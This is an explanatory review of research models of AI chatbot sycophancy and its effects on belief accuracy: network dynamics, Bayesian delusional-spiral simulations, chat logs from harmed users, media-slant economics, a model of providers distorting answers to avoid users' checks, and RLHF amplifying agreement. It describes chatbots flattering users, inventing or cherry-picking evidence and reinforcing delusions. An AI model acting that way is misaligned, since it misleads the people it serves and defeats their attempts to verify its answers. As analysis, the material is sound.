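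Sikder and colleagues compared the model with survey data on climate beliefs in US counties. They measured connectivity by how often people discuss climate change with friends and family, and bias by broadband access after controlling for discussion. As the model predicts, more people correctly believed that global warming is happening in counties where discussion was more common, and fewer did where broadband access was more common. Discussion, broadband access and the control variables together accounted for 65 percent of the variance. However, broadband access is a very indirect measure of confirmation bias, and the comparison doesn't test whether accuracy peaks in the middle.

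### Sycophantic chatbots with neighbours

Most mathematical models of sycophancy have one user alone with a chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues add other people. They describe person i by H_i, the log-odds that the person gives to a false belief. An H of 0 means 50 percent confidence, an H of 2 means about 88 percent, and a negative H means the person leans toward the truth. It changes according to

dH_i/dt = h(H_i) + J Σ_l A_il (H_l − H_i) + J Σ_j A_ij (H_A − H_i) − k_s ε_i(t)

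The first term covers the person and their chatbot. The two sums are the pull of ordinary neighbours and the pull of the well-informed "teachers". A is 1 for people who are linked and 0 otherwise, and J is the strength of conformity. The last term is noise.

The chatbot term comes from the same researchers' one-user model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*:

h(H) = aH − k_s μ − [(r₂ − r₁)(1 + cosh H) + (r₁ + r₂) sinh H]

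Here a is the strength of sycophancy, defined as how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. Left alone, the user drifts toward the false belief at rate r₁ and toward the truth at rate r₂. μ is the average quality of the chatbot's sources, and k_s is the weight the user gives them.

If r₁ and r₂ both equal r and the sources are left out, the equation near H = 0 is approximately dH/dt = (a − 2r)H. A slight lean toward either side fades if a is below 2r and grows if a is above it. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, the user ends up about 90 percent confident in whichever side they first leaned toward. In this model, sycophancy therefore does no lasting harm when a is below 2r, but it does no good at any setting.

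Neighbours alone don't correct the population's beliefs if chatbots have led most people into the same mistake. A link between two ordinary people pulls their beliefs toward each other by equal amounts, which keeps their beliefs close but doesn't directly change the population's average. The noise represents random variation in the sources and can occasionally move someone from one belief to the other. Strong conformity dampens these individual jumps, so the researchers leave noise out when they calculate the tipping point.

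The teachers ignore everyone else and move toward the truth at a constant speed v. If ω is the share of links that lead to teachers and ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per person, the average belief m of everyone else follows

dm/dt = h(m) + J⟨k⟩ω (H_A(0) − vt − m)

At first the false belief is stable, so small disturbances die out. As the teachers' pull grows, the stable point and the unstable point next to it move closer until they merge and vanish, and the population drops toward the truth. The paper's tipping point therefore marks when a society leaves a false belief, not when it adopts one, and stronger sycophancy delays it.

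A tipping point exists only if the ratio (a − J⟨k⟩ω) / (2√(r₁r₂)) is at least 1. Otherwise people recover gradually. The paper's first simulations default to a = 1, r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.4, which make the ratio at most 0.88, so by the paper's own test those populations shouldn't tip.

The model's assumptions also guarantee the eventual rescue. The teachers become more certain without limit, and their pull increases with distance, so even a handful must win in the end. The model can show how long that takes if its assumptions hold, but every parameter is an assumption. The formula for the tipping time matches simulations on several kinds of random network but fails on highly clustered ones, where people's friends tend to know each other, as they often do in real life.

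### Counting the same belief twice

An AI can also learn from the people it advises. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models N − 1 users and one AI, all estimating the same number. The users keep taking their own noisy measurements and tell the AI what they currently believe. The AI combines their beliefs and sends the result back to them.

A *trust matrix*, W, records how much weight each participant gives to another's stated certainty, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (taking it at face value). The AI gives each user a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI a weight of λ₂. Users don't talk to each other, so every other entry is 0.

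Suppose Ana tells the chatbot that the speed limit cut injuries by 20 percent. The chatbot combines her estimate with everyone else's and later tells her the figure is 14 percent. She treats this answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on her own belief. She becomes more certain and tells the chatbot so, and the chatbot counts her belief again.

Each round trip multiplies the certainty in circulation by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N is the number of users and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights. If this factor is more than 1, certainty grows exponentially, while users' new measurements add to it only at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh everything users learn later, and the probability that they converge on the truth is 0. If the factor is 1 or less, that probability is 1. With 100 users, the factor exceeds 1 when both weights are slightly above 0.1.

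That makes lock-in seem almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users, assuming λ₁ stays the same as N grows. If the AI instead gave its users a fixed total weight, adding users wouldn't bring the threshold any closer. Qiu and colleagues similarly note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less.

This AI tells everyone the same thing, so it isn't sycophantic in the usual sense. Its users end up agreeing with each other but wrong, so polarisation is low and belief error is high. If separate models were trained on different groups' feedback, each group might entrench its own mistake.

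The researchers also had the language model GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people and an authority that summarised their views back to them. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In one case, they started balanced around 0.5 and ended at about 0.9. Averaging alone wouldn't cause that shift, so the language model presumably added its own bias. The simulated people received no new evidence and the topics were largely matters of opinion, so the convergence isn't evidence that the group came to believe falsehoods.

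Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a dataset covering about a year, and measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over time, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at all three model updates they could test, which is what you would expect if newer models repeat people's own ideas back to them. But when they followed heavy users individually, the effect on their main measure fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). They say they don't know why the drops occurred. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't mean that anyone's beliefs became less accurate.

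Personalised AI messages don't have to make people's beliefs less accurate. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) tested real participants, who gave their beliefs and reasons, saw other people's and could then revise their own. Some also received a personalised message from a chatbot, which, as the title says, can increase accuracy. Grisold and Schneider found that personalisation had no meaningful effect in their simulated groups unless they also told the AI to agree or disagree.

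### When an AI rewrites what people say

Many people now use AI to polish what they write to each other. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models human-written arguments and posts on contested topics to edit, with instructions to preserve the voice and meaning. The models generally shifted the opinions anyway, for example toward gun control and against atheism. A model's stated opinion doesn't always predict the direction of the shift. The models expressed positive opinions of atheism when asked directly, but tended to edit posts against it.

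To see what such edits do to a network, the researchers use the rule

x_i(t+1) = s_i x_i(0) + (1 − s_i) Σ_j W_ij y_j(t)

Person i is pulled back toward their original opinion x_i(0), with stubbornness s_i, and otherwise follows what they read. W_ij is the influence of neighbour j, and y_j is the opinion in j's post after the AI has edited it. In the simplest version, y = mx + (1 − m)ν, so the AI pulls every post toward a fixed opinion ν. This has the same effect as giving everyone an extra neighbour whose opinion is always ν.

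If the average opinion is 0.4, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.9, one round of editing moves the average post by 0.04. Readers then shift toward the edited posts and write new ones, which the AI edits again. If everyone has a stubbornness s of 0.3 and the network is balanced, so that each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive, the average opinion eventually moves by about 0.076. This is the one-round shift multiplied by (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m)), which is about 1.9 here.

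Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with edits estimated from a language model. When 60 percent of users had the AI edit their posts, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. The shift grew as more people used the AI, with no sign of a threshold. However, the researchers assumed values for people's stubbornness and starting opinions, and assumed that AI users accepted every edit. They didn't measure whether reading edited posts changes anyone's mind.

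The editing formula has the same form as the formula for the AI's report in the simple model, with m in place of α and ν in place of the truth, though the agreement here is with the writer, not the reader. We can therefore use it to test different values of α in a network. Suppose the groups are again at 0.1 and 0.9, the truth is 0.5, stubbornness is 0.3 and people listen only to their own group. If ν is the truth, the gap between the groups shrinks from 0.8 to 0.24 at α = 0, to 0.37 at α = 0.5 and to 0.51 at α = 0.75, but doesn't shrink at α = 1. Partial agreement has no advantage over the truth here, as in the simple model when nobody rejects a report or leaves.

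A platform can change ν, which need not be the truth. On X, the chatbot Grok explains posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the published instructions for this feature to 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-choice posts 35 percent of the time and pro-life posts more than half the time. The researchers traced the difference to one line in the instructions, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

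## A rational user and a chatbot that agrees

In the simple model, a fully agreeable AI doesn't change users' opinions, because they average its report with what they already think. If they treat the report as new evidence, they become more certain every time the AI agrees. In February 2026, four researchers published a simulation that works this way. The simulated user has no confirmation bias and follows Bayes' rule, but can still end up almost certain of something false.

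### One round at a time

Suppose Dev has just moved to Ana and Ben's town, where the lower speed limit does reduce injuries. He doesn't know whether it does, so he starts at 50 percent. His evidence comes from individual streets. If the limit works, injuries fall on three streets in five and rise on the other two. If it doesn't, they fall on two in five and rise on the other three. The streets are invented, but the probabilities come from the simulation.

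In each round, Dev first states a view, which he picks at random in proportion to his belief. If his belief is at 50 percent, he is equally likely to say that the limit works or that it doesn't. The chatbot then privately looks up the results for two streets and tells him about one of them. Finally, Dev updates his belief.

The *sycophancy rate*, π, is the chance that a reply is sycophantic. In a sycophantic reply, the chatbot reports whatever will most increase Dev's confidence in the view he has just stated, and makes something up if neither street supports that view. In any other reply, it picks one of the two streets at random and reports it truthfully.

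This differs from the agreement weight, α. At α = 0.5, every report is halfway between the evidence and the user's belief, so a user who knows α can work out what the evidence was, as Ben did with his chatbot. At π = 0.5, about half the replies are honest and the rest are wholly sycophantic, and even a user who knows π can't tell which ones to believe.

Say Dev's first guess is that the limit doesn't work, and the chatbot tells him about a street where injuries rose. He assumes it picked the street at random. A rise is 1.5 times as likely if the limit doesn't work (3/5 against 2/5), so his odds that it doesn't work go from 1:1 to 3:2, which makes him 60 percent confident in the wrong answer. He therefore has a 60 percent chance of stating it again in the next round, and if he does, a sycophantic chatbot can confirm it again.

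Every report multiplies or divides his odds by 1.5, so only the number of confirmations minus the number of contradictions matters. Eleven net confirmations of the wrong answer raise his confidence in it to 98.9 percent, and twelve raise it to 99.2 percent, or odds of about 130 to 1.

### How often the user ends up certain and wrong

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer, an outcome they call catastrophic delusional spiralling.

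An honest chatbot can also cause this if, by chance, it picks a long run of misleading streets. But even if the conversation never ends, the chance of ever getting 12 net misleading reports is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8 percent. At π = 0.1, the simulated rate was already above this baseline. With the same settings and unlimited rounds, the chance is about 3 percent.

At π = 1, the rate reaches about half because the facts no longer influence what Dev hears. Whichever view he happens to state first has an advantage, and he is equally likely to end up with either. So if a thousand people like Dev each had their own fully sycophantic chatbot, roughly 500 would become sure that the limit works and 500 would become sure that it doesn't. Sycophancy can therefore polarise people who began with the same belief and had access to the same evidence, as well as preserve existing differences.

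Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the model with 50 rounds. At the end, 44.5 percent of users were certain of the false answer when π = 0.8 and 50.6 percent when π = 1.

Between these extremes there is a tipping point at π = 1/6. Someone who is already sure of the false answer states it every time, so a reply supports it with probability π + 0.4(1 − π). If π is above 1/6, this probability is more than one half, and more conversation tends to keep them wrong. Below that value, even this user hears more true reports than false ones and will tend to recover if they keep talking.

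Random errors do less damage than sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot ignores the facts and tosses a coin to decide what to report. Dev would treat the reports as evidence, and would become 99 percent sure of the false answer at some point in about 23 percent of 100-round conversations. That is less than half the rate for a fully sycophantic chatbot. The coin tosses don't depend on what Dev believes, so he is as likely to drift back as to go further.

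### A chatbot that reports only true facts

A chatbot that can't make things up can still choose which of the two streets to mention. When Dev says the limit doesn't work, a truthful report about a randomly chosen street supports him 40 percent of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can support him truthfully unless injuries decreased on both streets, which happens 36 percent of the time, so 64 percent of its sycophantic replies support his false view.

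This helps because Dev now hears some contradictions even at π = 1. The tipping point rises from 1/6 to about 0.42. But Dev doesn't know the facts are selected, so each one still moves him as much as a randomly chosen fact would. In the original simulation, false certainty became less common but still rose with π, and was significantly above the baseline even at π = 0.1. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* tests the same kind of biased sampling on people.

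The chatbot's selective answers to Ana and Ben work the same way, and a fact-checker reading them line by line would find no errors.

### A user who expects sycophancy

The other remedy is to warn the user. In the simulation, a warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often the chatbot replies sycophantically (π). They start by treating every value of π as equally likely, and update their beliefs about π and the question together.

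A warning makes agreement count for less than disagreement. Suppose Dev knew that π was 0.5. If he says the limit doesn't work, the chatbot will support him with probability 0.8 if he is right and 0.7 if he is wrong, so its support raises his confidence only from 50 to 53 percent. But if the chatbot contradicts him, the reply must be honest, and his confidence falls by the full 10 points, to 40 percent. He would need 35 confirmations in a row to reach 99 percent, instead of 12 without the warning.

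In practice, a warned user has to estimate π from the conversation, and a run of honest replies that happen to support his view looks a lot like sycophancy. In the original simulation, false certainty was much rarer among warned users than among unwarned ones, but still significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It declined from 0.6 upward, because a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything is easy to recognize as sycophantic. So for a warned user, partial sycophancy is more dangerous than full. In the simple model with a tolerance limit, by contrast, partial agreement was the best setting.

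At high values of π, warned users correctly conclude that they can't trust the chatbot, so their beliefs mostly stay near 50 percent. They avoid becoming certain of a falsehood, but full sycophancy still isn't useful to them because they don't learn the truth.

Warned users became falsely certain more often when the chatbot was also limited to true facts than when it could invent them. With both remedies in place, the rate was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upward. The researchers suggest that selection among true facts is harder to detect, because a chatbot that sometimes has to contradict users looks honest.

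Still, the remaining risk is small in absolute terms. Because warned users understand how the chatbot works, they can be 99 percent sure and wrong in at most about 1 percent of conversations, averaged over all the values of π they consider possible. The researchers reply that small rates matter, since 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people. Konigsberg found rates below 0.2 percent for warned users, but ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations per setting, too few to detect small increases.

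This result depends on users understanding the chatbot. Real warnings are vaguer than the one in the simulation, and a user who underestimates the chatbot's sycophancy will give its agreement too much weight. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by contrast, models users who discount sycophancy correctly on average, so sycophancy doesn't distort their choices on average.

### Passing it on

Konigsberg also added a second conversation. After 50 rounds with the chatbot, the user talks for 10 rounds to a listener who takes them at their word. The listener's average belief in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower if the chatbot was fully sycophantic than if it was impartial. The difference was only 1.6 points if the chatbot was just as sycophantic but limited to true facts.

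Warned users almost never became certain of the falsehood, but the warning barely helped their listeners, who still ended up 9.8 points lower. Konigsberg concludes that warned users have a subtle bias, which spreads easily because their moderate views don't arouse suspicion.

A simpler explanation than contagion is that warned users' listeners are worse off because they miss the truth they would otherwise have heard. Users of an impartial chatbot, the comparison group, have mostly learned the truth and pass it on. Unwarned users of a fully sycophantic chatbot are about half right and half wrong, so their average belief is around 50 percent. Warned users have learned almost nothing, so their average is also around 50 percent. We'd expect the listeners of these two groups to have similar averages too, even if warned users spread no falsehoods.

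*Playing games with knowledge* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) has a similar problem with averages. An average belief near 0.5 can mean that nobody has learned anything, or that people have become certain of opposite things. Beaumaster and Schrater re-ran the model at π = 0.9 with several safeguards. One safeguard eliminated extreme false beliefs but left the average belief at 0.50. They rejected it for preventing learning, and proposed that a good safeguard should leave the average outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55. With no safeguard, the average was 0.54, which should also fail, although they list it as a pass. Without a safeguard, 53.6 percent of users were more than 90 percent sure of the false answer.

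Beaumaster and Schrater's preferred safeguard cut the rate of extreme false beliefs to 9 percent. It saves a copy of the user's beliefs while they look healthy and restores it if the user seems to be seeking validation. This works in a simulation because the researchers can edit the user's beliefs directly. A real chatbot can only try to change a person's beliefs through what it says. The researchers also tested the safeguard with GPT-4o as the chatbot, but the user was still simulated.

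### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulated user has only one source of information. Suppose Dev also hears from a neighbour about one randomly chosen street for each chatbot reply, and gives the neighbour's report and the reply equal weight. The tipping point for a chatbot that can invent facts then doubles, from 1/6 to 1/3. With m outside facts per reply, it is (1 + m)/6, so with five, even a fully sycophantic chatbot can't keep him certain of a falsehood indefinitely. The result is most worrying for people who rely on a chatbot for nearly everything, or who have learned to dismiss their other sources, as members of an echo chamber do.

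The evidence in this example is also deliberately weak. If injuries decreased on nine in ten streets when the limit worked, and on one in ten when it didn't, the tipping point would be about 0.44. But each report would be more persuasive, and three net confirmations would be enough to make Dev 99 percent sure. Clearer evidence makes lasting mistakes less likely, but it also lets a chatbot that invents evidence mislead a trusting user faster.

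The simulation also assumes that the question has only two possible answers. If a user were estimating the size of the effect instead, they could be slightly wrong, and a chatbot could move its estimate slightly toward the user's. The simulation can't show what such a compromise would do. It also can't show whether agreement keeps people listening, because the simulated user never rejects a report for being too far from their own view and never stops using the chatbot.

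Finally, the chatbot receives the user's view in every round. If Dev asked "What happened to injuries after the change?" without saying what he thought, the chatbot would have less to agree with, although one that stores earlier conversations might already have his view.

### Getting back out

Twelve contradictions would take Dev from 99.2 percent back to 50 percent, so his certainty isn't hard to reverse if he hears the evidence. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, published in June 2026, treats belief more like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for the truth and one for the falsehood. Sycophancy deepens the valleys, and evidence tilts the landscape toward the truth. Random variation in the sources occasionally knocks the ball from one valley into the other.

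As in the network version of this model, a false valley exists without outside evidence if a, the strength of sycophancy, is above 2r, where r is the rate at which a user with no natural lean would change their mind unaided. The chatbot equation given there also shows how much evidence removes that valley. The evidence exerts a steady pull of k_s μ, the weight the user gives the sources times their average quality. With r = 0.5, removing the valley takes a pull of about 0.33 if a is 1.5, 0.90 if a is 2, and 2.46 if a is 3. Doubling the strength of sycophancy from 1.5 to 3 therefore raises the required pull more than sevenfold. With weaker evidence, a well-timed random push can still move the user out of the valley, but random pushes can also move people back.

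Selective truth is more dangerous here than in the February simulation. The model represents it as μ = −bH, meaning that the chatbot finds more support for a belief the more strongly the user holds it. The evidence then adds to sycophancy instead of opposing it, and a false valley appears if a + k_s b is above 2r. For example, if r = 0.5, the threshold is 1, so sycophancy of a = 0.8 wouldn't create a false valley alone, but it would with selective evidence at k_s = 0.5 and b = 1, which brings the total to 1.3. The problem gets worse as the user trusts the chatbot's sources more.

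The two models differ because they assume different things about which facts are available to the chatbot. In the February simulation, it has two facts to choose from, and sometimes both contradict the user. In this one, it can always find a fact that supports the user. This seems closer to the truth when a chatbot with web access is asked about a popular controversy, while the February assumption seems closer for a narrow question with only a few good studies.

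One proposed test is for a user to start several separate conversations while uncertain, leaning slightly one way in some and slightly the other way in others. If the chatbot finds evidence for whichever side the user leans toward, it may be sycophantic. Ana and Ben could do much the same by comparing the answers they get.

In all of these models, the chatbot's tendency to agree is fixed in advance. A real system might agree more after agreement pleases the user, so a conversation could start below the tipping point and cross it later. Beaumaster and Schrater describe chatbots that companies have optimised for user satisfaction, but their simulated chatbot doesn't adapt during a conversation. According to *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Gallacher's *When conformity becomes structural* (2026) extends the February model with a coupled feedback loop but relies on heuristic arguments and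 case studies to explain how users move between states.

### What real conversations can confirm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Many of the participants came from a support group, and one died by suicide. Around half of the logs involved supposed scientific breakthroughs, such as faster-than-light travel, and around half involved AI sentience.

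The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and checked a sample by hand. The model flagged signs of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of chatbot messages. This isn't an estimate of π, because the label covers six behaviours, including summarising what the user has just said, which a chatbot can do without agreeing. It is more telling that the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 percent of messages.

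The study can't show how often sycophancy leads to delusions, because the researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions and had no comparison group of people who used similar chatbots without coming to harm. Clinical delusions are also fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, unlike the false certainty in the February simulation, where Dev always updates by Bayes' rule.

The logs can help answer the narrower question of whether the chatbot influences the user or only echoes them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted two statistical models to almost the same set of messages, one in which the user and the chatbot influence each other and one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user. The two-way model fitted much better, as the feedback theory predicts. But a better fit doesn't prove causation, since something outside the conversation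 could have affected what the user wrote. The researchers note that inducing such episodes in an experiment would be unethical.

They also found a pattern that the February model leaves out. A user's delusional message affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first and lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, those earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

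In the February model, the chatbot responds only to the user's latest statement. If Dev voices doubts, a sycophantic reply supports them, which gives him a chance to change his mind. A chatbot that sticks to what it said earlier might instead argue him out of his doubts. Making a chatbot less eager to agree wouldn't necessarily fix this, and could make it worse if the chatbot learned to hold its position whether or not that position was true.

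We also can't tell from the logs whether truthful replies would have worked better. Mehta and colleagues modelled the effect of messages that endorsed delusions, but not of corrections or refusals, and they cite clinical work suggesting that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. That finding resembles the tolerance limit in the simple model, but it comes from treating people with delusions, who may react to contradiction quite differently from someone who is wrong about a speed limit.

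## Why a provider might shade answers toward the user

The models so far take a chatbot's tendency to agree with users as given. But a company decides how to build and train its chatbot, so what does it gain from one that agrees? Economists asked much the same question about newspapers two decades ago.

### Readers who enjoy agreement

The simplest answer is that customers like it. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, start with readers who enjoy news that fits their beliefs but dislike blatant slant. If b is a reader's belief, d is the data and n is what the newspaper reports, the reader's enjoyment falls by

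χ(n − d)² + φ(n − b)²

where χ is how much they dislike slant and φ is how much they dislike contradiction. The report that pleases this reader most is

n = φ/(χ + φ) · b + χ/(χ + φ) · d

This has the same form as the AI's report in the simple model, with α = φ/(χ + φ), so the reader's tastes now determine the agreement weight. If Ana dislikes slant and contradiction equally, α is 0.5, and the newspaper gives her the half-shaded figure of 13 percent. A reader who doesn't mind contradiction gets the data unaltered.

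A newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false, just as the chatbot did with its selective answers to Ana and Ben. If unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, one paper can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and leave out the old rate, while another runs "Turnaround in Sight" and mentions only the 0.2-point rise.

Competition doesn't remove the slant. If all readers share a belief, two rival newspapers slant just as much as a monopolist would, but charge less. If readers disagree, a monopolist aims for the middle, unless the readers are too far apart to serve together. Two rivals instead move apart to soften price competition. With beliefs spread evenly from −10 to 10, they slant toward −15 and 15, beyond even their most extreme readers. Someone who reads both papers can still recover all the facts, because each prints what the other leaves out.

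A chatbot can give every user a different slant, so its maker doesn't have to choose an audience. The closest case in Mullainathan and Shleifer is a monopolist with two newspapers, who would cater to readers' tastes but wouldn't go beyond the most extreme tastes. This suggests that a chatbot would shade its answers toward each user's own view, as in the simple model.

### Judging a source by whether it agrees

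Users may reward agreement even if they only want the truth. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) consider a consumer who doesn't know how good a source is and has to judge it by its reports.

Ana is again 80 percent sure that the lower speed limit reduced injuries. Suppose she thinks her chatbot is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 60 percent of the time). She expects an excellent chatbot to say "it worked" 80 percent of the time, and a mediocre one to say so 56 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). If she hears "it worked", her confidence that the chatbot is excellent rises from 50 to 59 percent. If she hears "it didn't work", it falls to 31 percent.

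For Ben, at 30 percent, the same calculation gives 39 percent confidence in the chatbot after "it worked" and 56 percent after "it didn't work". A mediocre chatbot could therefore look better to both of them by telling each what they already think.

Neither Ana nor Ben is reasoning badly. Gentzkow and Shapiro find that slant emerges even when consumers follow Bayes' rule, and even though it can leave everyone in the market worse off. They predict less slant when consumers get independent evidence about the truth.

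### A company that wants its chatbot to look reliable

This reasoning can reverse when the answer is a number instead of a yes or no. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, start from the fact that companies advertise what their chatbots do best, such as answering 96 percent of graduate-level mathematics questions correctly. Ben can't tell from that score how reliable the chatbot is on road safety, and the company wants it to look just as reliable there.

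In this theory, the user and the company share a prior belief, a bell curve centred on what the user expects. Suppose Ben expects the speed limit to have had no effect. The chatbot receives a noisy signal of the truth and forms its best estimate by moving a fraction β of the way from the prior to the signal. The more precise the signal, the larger β should be. The company advertises a precision of β_H, but the chatbot's precision on this topic is lower, at β_L.

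If the signal points to a 10 percent reduction in injuries, a chatbot with β = 0.97 should answer 9.7 percent, and one with β = 0.3 should answer 3 percent. Both answers are honest. The second is closer to Ben's expectation because a weak signal shouldn't move anyone far from a sound prior. An answer is sycophantic only if it is closer to the prior than the chatbot's best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further from the prior than that estimate.

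When a chatbot gives estimates, answers further from what the user expected are therefore a sign of quality. In the yes-or-no example, by contrast, an excellent source agreed with Ana more often than a mediocre one did. A company that only wanted to imitate a better chatbot would exaggerate how far its estimates are from the user's expectations.

Before anyone asks a question, the company commits to a *reporting policy*, a rule that turns the chatbot's best estimate into its answer. Ben knows the rule, but he doesn't know whether he is using a chatbot as precise as advertised or the weaker one. He sees the answer, may check it, and then updates his belief about which one he has. A check reveals the truth. The company wants Ben to be as confident as possible, on average, that the chatbot matches the advertising, which amounts to minimising

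loss = KL(Q‖P) + D₀ E[c] + E[c (r − t)²] / (2v)

Here t is the chatbot's best estimate and r is its answer, both measured from the prior. c is the probability that the user checks, and E is the average over all the estimates the chatbot might form.

The first term measures how much the spread of the chatbot's answers, Q, differs from the spread the advertised chatbot would produce, P. If the answers stay too close to what users expect, users have reason to doubt the advertising even if they never check.

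The second is the reputation lost when people check honest answers. The weaker chatbot's answers tend to be further from the truth, so each check lowers its reputation by an average of D₀. The company can't change D₀, but it can steer the chatbot toward answers that people check less often.

The third is the extra penalty for distortion, since an answer moved away from the best estimate tends to be further from the truth when someone checks it. The penalty grows with the square of the distortion and is larger when v, the uncertainty that would remain after using the advertised chatbot, is small.

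None of the terms rewards agreement. The user doesn't enjoy agreement or treat it as evidence of quality, so any sycophancy must come from how people check answers.

### How checking changes the answers

Cheng and Reshidi prove that truthful reporting is never the company's best policy, however users check its answers. A small distortion of a truthful answer can bring a gain proportional to its size, while the loss from the third term is proportional to its square, so the gain is larger when the distortion is small enough. Truthfulness could be optimal only if the risk of being checked cancelled that gain at every possible answer, and no pattern of checking does this.

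If users are equally likely to check any answer, the best policy multiplies every estimate's distance from the prior by the same factor. This factor falls as users check more, but it is always more than 1. With β_H = 0.97 and β_L = 0.3, it is about 1.80 if users check nothing, 1.19 if they check a quarter of answers, and 1.06 if they check everything. If the honest estimate is 5 points from what the user expected, the chatbot's answer is about 9, 6 or 5.3 points away in these three cases.

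If users check surprising answers more often, the second term favours answers close to what they already believe. When the difference in checking is large enough, every optimal policy is sycophantic for at least some estimates. In one example with the same precisions, the chance of a check rises from zero for a completely expected answer toward a quarter for very surprising ones. The company's best policy shades about 85 percent of estimates toward the user's prior belief. It exaggerates the rest, which are far from that prior, because the chance of a check has levelled off there.

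If the advertised precision is high, even a small difference in how often a user checks surprising and unsurprising answers can make sycophancy worthwhile. By the paper's formula, at an advertised precision of 0.97, this can happen when the user checks every surprising answer and nine in ten unsurprising ones, provided that checking rises steeply enough between the two. At 0.6, the formula can't guarantee sycophancy under any pattern of checking. A check on an honest answer damages the provider's reputation about a hundred times as much at 0.97 as at 0.6, because the provider has promised so much more precision.

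It is unclear whether people check surprising answers more. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only information that seems obviously false, and 38.9 percent said that high stakes prompt them to check. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68 percent of participants said they always verify factual content. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' general tendency to check had the strongest influence on whether they checked.

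People seem to check answers at a fixed personal rate rather than more often when an answer surprises them, and the theory predicts exaggeration when the rate is fixed. But people may overstate how regularly they check, and even a small increase in checking after surprising answers could be enough to make a provider shade answers toward the user. None of these findings measures how checking changes with how far an answer is from what the user believed.

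If Ben only wants an accurate estimate, he should check surprising answers less, since they are more likely to come from the better chatbot. But he has a reason to check them more if more is at stake for him when an answer is surprising. For example, his employer might blame him for a bad answer only if it leads him to change his delivery routes.

### Differences between topics

The theory predicts that, at a fixed advertised precision, sycophancy fades when the chatbot's information about a subject is either very poor or almost as good as advertised. When the information is very poor, its honest estimates are all close to the prior, and the company has to spread them out to make the chatbot look informed. When the information is almost as good as advertised, the company has little to hide, and the remaining distortion is exaggeration.

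Advertising higher precision makes sycophancy more common when users are more likely to check answers that surprise them more. If the advertised precision is high enough, the chatbot also shades its answers more on topics where its remaining uncertainty is large compared with the spread of its honest estimates. A wider gap between advertising and performance therefore doesn't always mean more sycophancy, because the effect depends on which of the two changed.

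Cheng and Reshidi cite research showing that language models adopt a wrong answer from a self-described expert more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This is consistent with their theory, but also with the most common explanation of sycophancy, which involves no strategy.

### Training on approval

Companies often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to score those answers highly.

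*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(κr), where r is the answer's reward and κ is the strength of the training. If κ is 2 and the reward for agreeing with a user's false claim is 1 point higher than the reward for correcting it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. A chatbot that agreed 20 percent of the time before training will then agree 65 percent of the time, but one that agreed 1 percent of the time will reach only 7 percent.

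So a chatbot with high confidence in its arithmetic barely changes, while one with low confidence about international law changes a lot. Because the training explanation also predicts differences between topics, those differences alone don't favour the strategic theory. Shapira and colleagues experimented with different models and datasets and found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

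A ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a product can come to shade answers toward the user. The update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

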